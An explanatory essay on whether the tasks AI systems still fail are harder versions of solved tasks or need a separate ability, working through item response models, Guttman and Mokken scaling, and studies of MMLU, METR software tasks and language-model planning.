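# Whether the tasks AI still fails are harder versions of solved tasks or a different kind of task

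## What it means for tasks to lie on one scale of difficulty

Researchers measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by counting how many tasks they complete from a set, and these counts have risen fast. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad consensus that the popular test sets are running out of tasks that the best systems fail. The makers of several sets have had to publish successors within two years. AI systems still fail some tasks, and it is often unclear what those tasks have in common.

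If a system solves 90 tasks out of 100, the ten it fails may be harder versions of tasks it already solves. In that case, further general improvement will probably enable it to solve most of them. But if the ten tasks require something the system lacks, its rise from 80 to 90 is almost no guide to when it will reach 100. Anyone who forecasts what AI will be able to do has to take a position on this, often without stating it.

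Arguments about AI and work depend on the same point. The December 2025 essay *The Shape of AI* disputes the view that relative weaknesses hardly matter. On that view, human ability is mostly fixed and AI ability is growing, so a system could remain worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still become better at it than any person. The essay's main counterexample is that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks, a gap that may prove harder to close than researchers expect and could leave otherwise very capable systems unable to do some work. The optimistic view holds only if progress extends to every important weakness.

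### Terms

An *item* is one task or question in a test, which a grader marks as solved or failed. A *benchmark* is a set of items with a common way of scoring them. A *response matrix* is a table with one row per AI system and one column per item, with a 1 where the system solved the item and a 0 where it failed. The matrix in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,348 language models and 5,761 items, or nearly eight million cells.

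A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* defines the frontier by capability alone, with no threshold for a model's size or computing power. The set of frontier models changes as models improve, so a claim about what frontier models cannot do needs a date.

During a test, the software around a model, called the *harness*, controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps and use tools. As the AI developer Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of an agent is a test of the model and the harness together.

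### One order, and what breaks it

Suppose four systems attempt five tasks, with these results:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a Guttman pattern, each system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. The pattern is named after Louis Guttman, who studied such scales in the 1940s. You can tell from a system's total score exactly which tasks it solved, so a system with two points must have solved the two easiest tasks.

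The last two columns contain only zeros, so the table doesn't show whether task 4 is easier than task 5, or whether either belongs on the same scale as tasks 1 to 3. This is a problem for forecasters, because the unsolved tasks are the ones they care about.

Now suppose that developers improve A and B, and two cells change:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
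| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |

System A solves task 4 and fails task 5, so task 4 has to come earlier in the order. System B does the reverse, so task 5 has to come earlier. No order satisfies both, and swapping the two columns only moves the violation from one row to the other. Because both systems score four out of five, we can no longer tell from the score which tasks each one solved.

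A single crossing of this kind means little, since a model that solves an item on one run may fail it on the next. Item response models, which estimate each system's ability and each item's difficulty from a response matrix, allow for this by replacing the sharp cut-off with a probability of success. A crossing that persists over many items is harder to attribute to chance. Luo and colleagues compare two models built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose totals differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug does better on logical deduction about three objects, with 250 items in each group. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives a starker case from two OpenAI models. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics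 competition, o4-mini scored slightly higher than o3, but on one of the paper's tests of writing formal logic proofs, o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%.

Even a solid crossing, where each of two models does better on different tasks, does not establish that the tasks measure two abilities. Luo and colleagues also tested two variants of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on 250 questions about humorous edits to names. The variants got 109 and 113 right. One was ahead by about 30 percentage points where the correct answer was option A, and the other by about 35 points where it was option C. No single order of difficulty fits those results, but it would be strange to call being better at questions whose answer is A a separate ability. A misfit is evidence of a missing ability only if it can be traced to something the tasks require of a solver.

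### What the two accounts predict

On the *single-scale account*, all items have the same order of difficulty for every system, and unsolved items are further along it. An item can be further along without requiring any new idea. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of an exercise made of ten simple additions that counts as solved only if all ten are right. The exercise is much harder than a single addition but requires the same reasoning. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent errors, solves the exercise about 60% of the time. At 99% per sum, that rises to about 90%.

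On the *separate-dimension account*, the unsolved items need an ability that can stay the same while performance on solved items rises. Developers might still supply that ability next month, but progress on the solved items would not have helped anyone predict it.

If tasks lie on one scale of difficulty, every developer's systems should solve them in roughly the same order, and the next tasks they master should be those the best systems already solve occasionally. Gains will also shift toward harder tasks simply because systems have little room to improve on easy tasks they already pass. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked for this shift in data from METR, an organization that rates tasks by how long they take people, and found that a statistical model with a single rising ability reproduced most of it. The fit was less complete on competitive programming problems, where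 AI models released after September 2024 solved hard problems about 25% of the time, compared with the 18% implied by their results on easy and medium ones.

Under the separate-dimension account, models solve tasks in a less regular order than they would if all tasks lay on one scale. Accuracy on an item can stay near zero through several generations of models that improve on other tasks, then rise abruptly. One developer's models can also solve an item long before other developers' models do.

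The two cases should also differ in how much systems agree on which items they solve. On a single scale, a stronger system solves whatever a weaker one solves, apart from some noise. If separate abilities matter, systems with equal totals can solve different items, as A and B do above. However, if every current system lacks the same ability, they all fail the items that require it and agree perfectly on them. Agreement is therefore good evidence that systems do not differ in some hidden ability, but it does little to rule out an ability they all lack.

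The accounts differ most clearly on whether general progress carries over. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that closely match them. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, since they all rise together. But in the contingent world, developers have to invest in every percentage point on every benchmark, and broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does.

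This makes a history of rising scores weaker evidence for a single scale than it first appears. Epoch AI proposes a better test, which is to take an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and see whether their scores on it follow their general capability. But outsiders do not know what models saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for them. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also probably attract more attention than the rest, which would make exceptions look more common than they are.

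### Failures that come from the test

Some failures come from a flaw in the task or the test setup, although both accounts assume that a failure reflects some limit of the system. Anthropic describes a problem that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. A task may ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the grading program looks in one particular place, so an agent can follow every instruction and still fail. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, and the grader marked it as a failure. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task rather than a lack of ability. This is a rule of thumb from engineers and isn't based on a count of such cases.

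The setup can also lack something a solver needs. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that fail because they meet a CAPTCHA (a check that a visitor is human), hit a limit on the number of requests, or get stuck on a fragile button. They propose letting a person step in when the obstacle is unrelated to the ability under test. They tried this with an agent that had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention when it forgot where certain credentials were. That lapse could be blamed on the model or on a harness that failed to keep the information in view, and many real failures are similarly ambiguous.

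Harnesses also make successes hard to interpret. Developers and testers usually run newer models in newer harnesses, as Meng and colleagues point out, so when a long-unsolved agent task is finally solved, it can be impossible to tell whether the model or the harness made the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that results depend so heavily on the chosen examples and the wording of the prompt that it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something.

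A broken item, a very hard item, and an item that needs an ability no system has all appear as a column of zeros in a response matrix. Telling them apart requires information from outside the matrix, such as a careful reading of the item, a correct solution from a person, or a run with a different harness.

### Difficult for whom

A task is difficult only relative to some group of solvers. Long division is hard for a child and trivial for a calculator, but the child can recognize a face and the calculator cannot. Such observations about AI date back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use "jaggedness" for the uneven profile of AI abilities and call it "an inherently anthropocentric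 concept". By their measure, a system that beat people by the same margin at every task would not be jagged.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the measure. It scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on the 2025 AIME, but 1.02 below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that looked for a time like an exception to general progress. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 standard deviations on the AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles had not fit the human order of difficulty, but in one model generation the gap between the two results shrank from about 3.0 standard deviations to 1.8.

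A task that people find easy and AI systems fail shows that the order of difficulty for people does not fit AI systems. By itself, it is not evidence for the separate-dimension account, because on a scale fitted to AI systems the task may be only slightly harder than the tasks they solve today.

Tasks that are harder for humans also tend to be harder for models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, grouped 200 items by how many of three human judgments were correct, and model accuracy generally rose with that number. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, scored 17.8% on the items that all three judgments got wrong and 46.8% on those that all three got right. But human difficulty was a poor guide to which items the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would fail. It solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three judgments got wrong. The researchers inspected those items by hand and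 found no single cause.

A difficulty ranking fitted to AI systems has a similar limitation, because the systems keep changing. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) re-estimated item difficulty from random subsets of its models, some as small as a quarter of the full set, and found that the rankings correlated with the originals at 0.998 or higher. But random subsets of one pool contain the same generations of models in about the same proportions, so this result does not show whether the ranking would hold for a new kind of model.

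The ADeLe Team, which gave the ten-additions example, explains why that could matter. Statistical methods find abilities by looking for differences between systems, so they miss any ability that nearly all systems of a generation have or nearly all lack. A gap shared by every current model would appear only as columns of zeros, and the analysis would not find it until a later model closed it.

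## How item response models test for a single scale

Pupils who sit different versions of an exam need comparable grades, so testing specialists separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it, mainly by using item response models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace these models to the 1930s and note that most large international school assessments, including PISA, rely on them. AI researchers now fit the same models to response matrices, with AI systems in place of pupils.

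### One ability

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P = σ(θ − b)

The probability that a system solves an item is P = σ(θ − b), where θ (theta) is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. A system with ability 1 has about a 12% chance of solving an item with difficulty 3, because σ(1 − 3) is about 0.12.

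In the Rasch model, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7. Items therefore keep the same order of difficulty for every system, which makes the model the strictest form of the single-scale account.

The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A higher a lowers the chance for systems below the item's difficulty and raises it for systems above. On an item of difficulty 3, raising a from 1 to 2 cuts the chance from about 12% to about 2% for a system with ability 1, and raises it from 88% to 98% for a system with ability 5. As a grows, the item approaches the sharp cut-off of a Guttman pattern. A three-parameter version, useful for multiple-choice tests, adds a floor for lucky guesses.

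When two items differ in discrimination, which one is harder can depend on the system's ability. Suppose item A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, while item B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 0.5. A system with ability −1 solves A about 12% of the time and B about 27%. A system with ability 2 solves A about 98% of the time and B about 62%. A is harder than B for the weaker system and easier for the stronger one, even though the model describes each system with a single ability. Persistent reversals of this kind rule out the Rasch model, but they do not by themselves rule out a single ability.

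Researchers fit either model by finding the abilities and item values that maximize the *likelihood*, the product of the probabilities of all the observed results. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only under *local independence*, which means that once we know a system's ability, knowing whether it succeeded on one item doesn't help predict whether it succeeded on another. A second ability usually violates this assumption, so researchers can use violations to detect one.

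The numbers have no meaning outside the fit that produced them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows that you can shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any prediction, so researchers have to fix its zero and unit by convention. Takayama and Shimizu also warn about small samples. A school assessment may have thousands of test takers, but an AI benchmark often has more items than systems, and difficulty estimates from tens or hundreds of systems can be much less precise. Running the same system again reduces noise but doesn't add a test taker. Many systems are also closely related, so a pool of 100 may hold less information than its size suggests.

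### Several abilities

With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the statistical model has to specify how they combine. In the *compensatory* form, they add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. With equal weights and an overall difficulty d:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

In the *non-compensatory* form, the solver needs both abilities, and the two chances multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

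*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil must be able to handle both fractions and equations, and no amount of skill with equations makes up for being unable to add fractions.

The choice matters most for lopsided solvers. The table sets every difficulty to zero:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Compensatory | Non-compensatory |
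|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | −2 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 53% |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 49% |

Raising the stronger ability from 4 to 8 makes success almost certain in the compensatory form but barely changes the chance of success in the non-compensatory form, where the weaker ability caps it at 12%. Raising the weaker ability from −2 to 0 lifts that capped chance to 49%.

This is the separate-dimension account in mathematical form. Finding two abilities in a response matrix is not enough to support that account, because if the abilities compensate for each other, general progress will still let systems solve the remaining items, unless those items depend almost entirely on the lagging ability. A forecaster who expects general progress to stall on some items needs evidence that those items require the lagging ability.

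Such evidence is hard to get from test results alone. Tamano and colleagues cite simulations in which researchers generated data from the non-compensatory form and then fitted both forms to it. The fits were very similar, particularly when solvers who were strong in one skill tended to be strong in the other. AI systems probably resemble that case, since newer systems tend to be better at most things. The average error was small, but the compensatory fit substantially underestimated the stronger skill of solvers who were weak in the other. The separate-dimension account attributes this lopsided profile to current AI systems.

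The non-compensatory form is also harder to fit, because it needs a separate difficulty for each ability. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) reports an attempt to fit it to a widely used physics test, but the calculations never converged. Researchers who skip this form may miss a second ability. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted both forms to language models' results on planning tasks in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, a second ability noticeably improved predictions only in the non-compensatory form.

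### Checks for a second ability

If one ability explains the results, whatever remains after accounting for it should be noise. This remainder, called the *residual*, is the observed score (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of success. If a system has a predicted 12% chance of solving an item and solves it, the residual is +0.88. Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic is the correlation between two items' residuals across all systems.

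Suppose four systems each have a predicted 50% chance on two items, both of which involve reading a diagram. If two systems solve both items and the other two fail both, Q3 is 1, and we might suspect that the two successful systems can read diagrams. If one system solves both, one solves neither and the other two each solve a different item, Q3 is 0. Researchers often flag item pairs with a Q3 above 0.20, as *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version* does for a questionnaire on nicotine addiction. Others flag pairs whose Q3 exceeds the average for all pairs by 0.2, as *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* does. A high value can also have a more mundane cause, such as two questions about the same passage, where misreading the passage leads to two wrong answers.

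Another warning sign is discrimination near or below zero. At zero, the curve is flat and strong systems do no better than weak ones, and below zero they do worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a scale fitted to safety benchmarks on which two tests that reward refusing harmful requests had weights of about +0.9, while a test that penalizes refusing harmless ones had −0.64. The "ability" on that scale was largely strictness. Some analyses cannot detect such reversals because they require discrimination to be positive. In the fits by Takayama and Shimizu and by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025), an item on which stronger systems do worse can appear only as a nearly flat one. Flat items are often just defective, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of theirs had wrong answer keys.

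Researchers can also look for systems whose answers do not fit their estimated ability. A simple measure is the number of *Guttman errors*, which are pairs of items where the system failed the easier one and solved the harder one. On five items ordered from easiest to hardest, where 1 means solved, a system with the results 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 has one error and a system with 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has six, although both solved three items. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different way of approaching the questions as reasons for odd patterns in human tests. An AI system that saw some of the answers in training would probably produce a similar pattern.

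Luo and colleagues include this kind of misfit in their statistical model. They give each system one ability (θ) and each item one level of easiness (β, the reverse of difficulty), but they also give every system and item a position on a two-dimensional map. The chance of success is σ(θ + β − distance), so a system does better on items near it. If θ + β is 1.5 for two systems on the same item, the system at distance 0.5 has a 73% chance of solving it and the system at distance 2.5 has a 27% chance. If a single scale were enough, the map would not improve predictions.

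A related check, used in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), matches AI models by estimated ability and then compares groups within each ability band. If the items measure only one thing, models of equal ability should do equally well on each item, whatever their group. A large gap on an item between equally able models from two developers would suggest that something besides ability affects the result.

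*Scalability coefficients* summarize how closely a set of items fits a Guttman pattern. The best known, Loevinger's H, is 1 minus the ratio of observed Guttman errors to the number expected by chance. If 80 out of 100 systems solve an easy item and 30 solve a hard one, we would expect 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 systems to solve only the hard item by chance. If three systems do so, H is 0.5, and if none do, H is 1. *Development of an international scale of socio-economic position based on household assets* gives the usual thresholds, where an H of 0.3 to 0.4 indicates a weak scale, 0.4 to 0.5 a medium one, and anything higher a strong one.

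These thresholds can mislead for AI, because H depends on how much the systems differ in ability. For two items that follow the Rasch model exactly, with difficulties −1 and 1, H is about 0.92 if half the systems have ability 3 and half have −3. If the abilities are 0.5 and −0.5 instead, H drops to about 0.12, although the same items still measure a single ability. A matrix that mixes tiny models with the best ones will tend to have a high H for that reason alone, and a low H among frontier models may only reflect how similar their abilities are.

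Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a newer coefficient for AI benchmarks. For each pair of items, they measure how much of the variation in one item's scores can be predicted from the other's using a rising curve, and they attach a minus sign if the association is negative. An item with a low average coefficient across its pairs is suspect, but the coefficient does not identify the cause, which could be a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a skill that the rest of the test does not require.

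The most direct check is to compare the predictions of statistical models with different numbers of abilities. Adding abilities never worsens the best possible fit to existing data, so researchers hide some results, fit each statistical model to the rest, and score its predictions for the hidden ones. The usual score is *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the statistical model gave to what happened. When a system succeeds, the loss is about 0.13 if the predicted chance of success was 88% and about 2.1 if it was 12%. A second ability is worth keeping if it lowers the average loss on the hidden results.

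With few AI systems, testing predictions on hidden results tends to favor simple models whether or not they are true. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) fitted several item response models to results from only nine systems. The more complex models fitted the visible data better, even after a standard penalty for complexity, but in three of four categories they predicted the hidden results worse than a one-parameter model did. A second ability could exist even if nine systems are too few to estimate it well. Larger samples do not always settle how many abilities there are. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 134 systems and found that predictions of hidden data improved sharply up to three abilities, while a common penalized measure of fit favored two.

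Even when a model with two abilities clearly fits better than a model with one, the fit does not show what the two abilities are. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers can rotate the axes of a multidimensional model without changing its predictions, so the fitted axes might correspond to "reasoning" and "vision" or to two mixtures of them. To interpret the axes, researchers have to read the items or specify in advance which items need which ability.

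### Items that every system fails

These checks don't work on an item that every system fails, because Q3 can be computed only when residuals vary, and a Guttman error occurs only when a system solves the harder item. Hardy and colleagues set the coefficient to zero when an item's results do not vary, so an item that is merely too hard gets the same value as one unrelated to the rest of the test.

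The results also don't determine how difficult an item is when every system fails it. Suppose three systems with abilities 0, 1 and 2 all fail an item with a discrimination of 1. Under the Rasch model, the probability of this result is about 61% if the item's difficulty is 3, 93% if it is 5, and 99.95% if it is 10. The likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty increases, so no finite difficulty fits best.

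With abilities held fixed, the best estimate of the item's difficulty, b, makes the expected number of solvers equal the actual number. If one of the three systems had solved the item, b would be about 1.8. If none did, the expected number would have to be zero, which no finite b can produce because every finite difficulty leaves each system some chance of solving the item.

A missing ability explains the failures equally well. Suppose the item has a general difficulty of 0, so the three systems are strong enough in most respects, but it also requires a second ability on which each falls 8 units short. The probability that all three fail is 99.93%, practically the same as for a single-scale item with difficulty 10. But the two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If developers raise the best system's general ability from 2 to 10, its chance of success rises to 50% on the single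 scale, but stays at about 0.03% if the second ability does not improve. Testing more systems that also fail would not show which forecast is right.

Researchers often leave out items that no model solves. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* kept only items on which its models' results differed. BRIDGE, a method that relates item difficulty to the time people need, dropped the tasks that no model solved from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure current systems, but a good single-scale fit to the remaining items is no evidence that the omitted ones lie further along the same scale.

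The alternative is to add a *prior*, an assumption made in advance about which difficulties are plausible. Hofmann and colleagues put priors on all the values they estimate, which keeps every estimate finite. For an unsolved item, however, the prior largely determines the answer. The table uses the same three failures and assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve centered on 0:

| Assumed standard deviation of difficulties | Estimated difficulty | Implied chance for the strongest system |
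|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 67% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 4% |

Someone who sees only the 1.3 estimate might conclude the item is within easy reach, but the only evidence is that all three systems failed it.

A model can also estimate difficulty from features of the task, such as its wording, the number of steps or the time people take. It needs some such information for a new question, which has no results yet. *Beyond Scores* (2026) reports that a one-ability model did no better than chance at predicting which unseen mathematics questions a system would get right, because it had no way to rank them. The paper's own method used labels for the abilities each question required, so the comparison tests whether information about the questions helps more than it tests one ability against several.

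Features of a question predict results better on familiar types of task than on new ones. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, trained a multidimensional model to predict results from the text of questions. Within one type of task, it was good at ranking questions by their difficulty for a given language model. On another type of task, its rankings were much closer to chance, even though the paper summarized performance by the 90th percentile across language models, which is a generous measure. Unsolved items may differ from solved ones at least as much as one type of task differs from another, so a rule learned on solved items needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it for unsolved ones.

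Recording more than success or failure helps. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability that a language model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question, so a wrong answer with 20% on the correct option counts for more than one with 1%. These probabilities are often missing for models that reason before answering, and open-ended tasks have no options to assign them to. For formal proofs, Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a checker that finds the first substantive error in each attempt, which can reveal progress on tasks that no model completes.

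Repeated runs could in principle separate the two explanations. In the example above, the strongest system is more than seven times as likely to succeed as the weakest if the item lies on the single scale, but less than twice as likely if all three systems lack a second ability. But all of these chances of success are below 0.04%, so measuring them would take at least tens of thousands of runs per system.

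### Order and distance

Even when an item has a finite difficulty, its distance from a system's ability depends on the assumed curve. On the Rasch scale, whose zero and unit are arbitrary, the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 2 to 3, but no response matrix could show whether this scale or a transformed one is correct. If we replace each ability θ with A = e^θ and each difficulty b with D = e^b, the model becomes P = A/(A + D) and every prediction stays the same. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so progress that looked steady on the old scale accelerates on the new one.

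Suppose the best system's ability rose from 2 to 3 over the past year, and an item has difficulty 6. If ability keeps rising by one unit a year, the system will have a 50% chance on the item in three years. On the exponential scale, ability rose from 7.4 to 20 and the item's difficulty is 403, so reaching a 50% chance at last year's pace takes about 30 years. The forecasts differ because a constant pace on one scale is not constant on the other. To choose between them, a forecaster needs evidence about how ability changes over time, such as a long record of ability that is straight on one scale and curved on the other.

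The shape of the curve also matters, especially for hard items. Some researchers use the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function. After rescaling, the two curves are almost identical in the middle but separate at the extremes. A task that a system solves once in 3,000 attempts is 8 units beyond its ability on the logistic curve and about 5.8 on the rescaled normal curve. Results on items of moderate difficulty would barely help researchers choose between the two.

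*Mokken scaling*, which Robert Mokken introduced in 1971, does not require choosing a curve. It assumes a single ability, local independence, and a chance of solving each item that never falls as ability rises. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) describes how to apply it to tests and questionnaires. The basic version is enough to rank solvers by their total scores. Ranking the items in the same order for every solver also requires that the items' curves do not cross, unlike those of items A and B above. *Measuring What Matters in Trial Operations* describes this further assumption as invariant item ordering.

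These orderings stay the same however the scale is stretched, so they are more reliable than the distances between items. An item with difficulty 5 comes before one with difficulty 6, and it still does if we exponentiate both numbers to get about 148 and 403. Predicting which of two items systems will master first therefore takes fewer assumptions than predicting when. The exception is items that every system has failed, which Mokken scaling cannot order either.

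## Whether AI systems agree on which tasks are hard

If tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI system, the tasks one system solves should help us predict which tasks another will solve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested this on METR's 170 software and research tasks, which range from one-second choices to projects that take people many hours. Sixteen models released between 2019 and 2025 each attempted every task about eight times. The average correlation between two models' success across the tasks was about 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

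### Item by item

That 0.73 is hard to interpret because the mix of tasks raises it and differences in overall ability lower it. Suppose two models each solve all 66 of METR's shortest tasks and 30% of the other 104, roughly GPT-4o's success rates on the two groups. Even if the models agreed on those 104 only as often as expected by chance, their results across all 170 tasks would correlate at about 0.48, because both do better on the short tasks.

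Suppose one model solves 30% of the tasks, and a stronger model solves those tasks plus enough others to reach 60%. Their results form a perfect Guttman pattern but correlate at only 0.53. A correlation of 0.73 is therefore compatible with a single order of difficulty, and also with a good deal of disagreement about the harder tasks.

Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, and Kwa and colleagues also point out that a sample with more of the hard ones would lower the estimates for all models together. The models evidently agree on which of these tasks are harder. But all 16 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and most ran in the same simple harness, which may have made them look more alike than AI systems in general.

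Hardy and colleagues give a reason to expect AI systems to agree on which tasks are hard. Human test takers usually differ in several abilities, but language models share a basic training objective of predicting Internet text. Hardy and colleagues hypothesize that this objective dominates performance across benchmarks, even after further training on instructions and human feedback.

Their results support the hypothesis indirectly. If a benchmark needed several unrelated abilities, their coefficient for finding defective questions would also flag many sound ones. On five subjects from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the coefficient ranked a randomly chosen defective question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one about 86% of the time. For high-school mathematics the figure was 91%. A dominant common ability would explain this, but a smaller second ability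 could exist alongside it, and the result cannot rule out an ability that every model lacks.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) tested directly for a second ability, using the answers of 1,000 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to all 14,042 MMLU questions. It compared a statistical model with a single ability to one with one ability for the 19 science and mathematics subjects and another for the remaining 38. MMLU's designers had drawn this division years earlier, so Paquin and Jain could not choose it to fit their data.

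The two abilities correlated at 0.965. Separating them improved predictions of hidden answers, and the improvement was almost certainly not due to chance, but it was tiny. Paquin and Jain had hidden 5% of about 14 million answers, and the total log-loss fell by 243.6, or about 0.00035 per hidden answer. With this much data, a statistical test can detect a second ability that barely improves predictions.

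A few models were much better at one group of subjects than the other. The difference was at most a quarter of a standard deviation for about 84% of models, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations better at science and mathematics. When the audit ranked models by science and mathematics alone instead of by total score, 11 of the top 50 dropped out, about as many as when it used arbitrary groups of subjects of the same size.

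Paquin and Jain also looked for a subtler break in the order of difficulty, in which stronger models lose more accuracy than weaker ones as questions require more reasoning steps. Their first estimate suggested a strong effect, with a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and its sensitivity to reasoning depth. However, a weak model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right whatever their depth, so its accuracy cannot fall much. Simulated data with guessing but no such effect produced an even stronger correlation, −0.90. Once they built guessing into the item response model, only a small effect remained.

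The pool of models limits how far these results extend. It contained 869 distinct models, but they came from just 50 combinations of family and size. They ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), and across such a wide range of sizes, almost any two academic skills will rise together. The pool included no closed frontier models.

### A case for two abilities

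Huang and colleagues got a different result on planning. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on 1,040 questions of eight types, all about sequences of actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or, in most cases, with files for keeping notes. Each combination of model and condition counted as a separate test taker.

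The table shows five of the seven item response models fitted. Lower values are better for log-loss and AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes every extra parameter.

| Fitted model | Log-loss on hidden results | Hidden results predicted correctly | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 |
| Two, compensatory | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 |
| Two, non-compensatory | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 |
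| Three, non-compensatory | 0.321 | 86.2% | 22,824 |
| Four, non-compensatory | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a second ability in the non-compensatory form. The gain of 0.032 per answer is about 90 times the gain in the MMLU audit, but it only raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the actual result from about 70% to 72%.

Huang and colleagues also cite BIC as evidence for two abilities. BIC is a measure whose penalty for extra parameters grows with the sample size, and the difference between their AIC and BIC values implies that they used a sample size of nine. But their 11 models produced at least 22 rows of results, and BIC would favor a single ability with a sample size of ten or more. The case for two abilities therefore depends on AIC and the hidden results.

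Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as judging single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what state it leads to, and the second as surveying many possible states, for instance to decide whether the goal can be reached. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the first ability rose steeply with model size, while the second hardly changed. Written reasoning and note files also raised the first ability but not the second. This pattern appeared in all three model families, and it is what the separate-dimension account predicts for unsolved tasks.

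To test this interpretation, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a correct list of the states it would otherwise have had to work out. Its accuracy on questions about reachable states rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. But its accuracy on another type of question, which depends heavily on the second ability, fell slightly from 53.8% to 52.3%, and on the hardest type it rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. If surveying states were the only obstacle, the list should have helped on all three.

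In another experiment, the model wrote a program to list the states. Accuracy on the reachability questions fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. The program listed the states correctly for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the final answer was right for all 325. Progress in programming might therefore help models solve these questions, which seem to need a separate ability, even if the models get no better at surveying states unaided.

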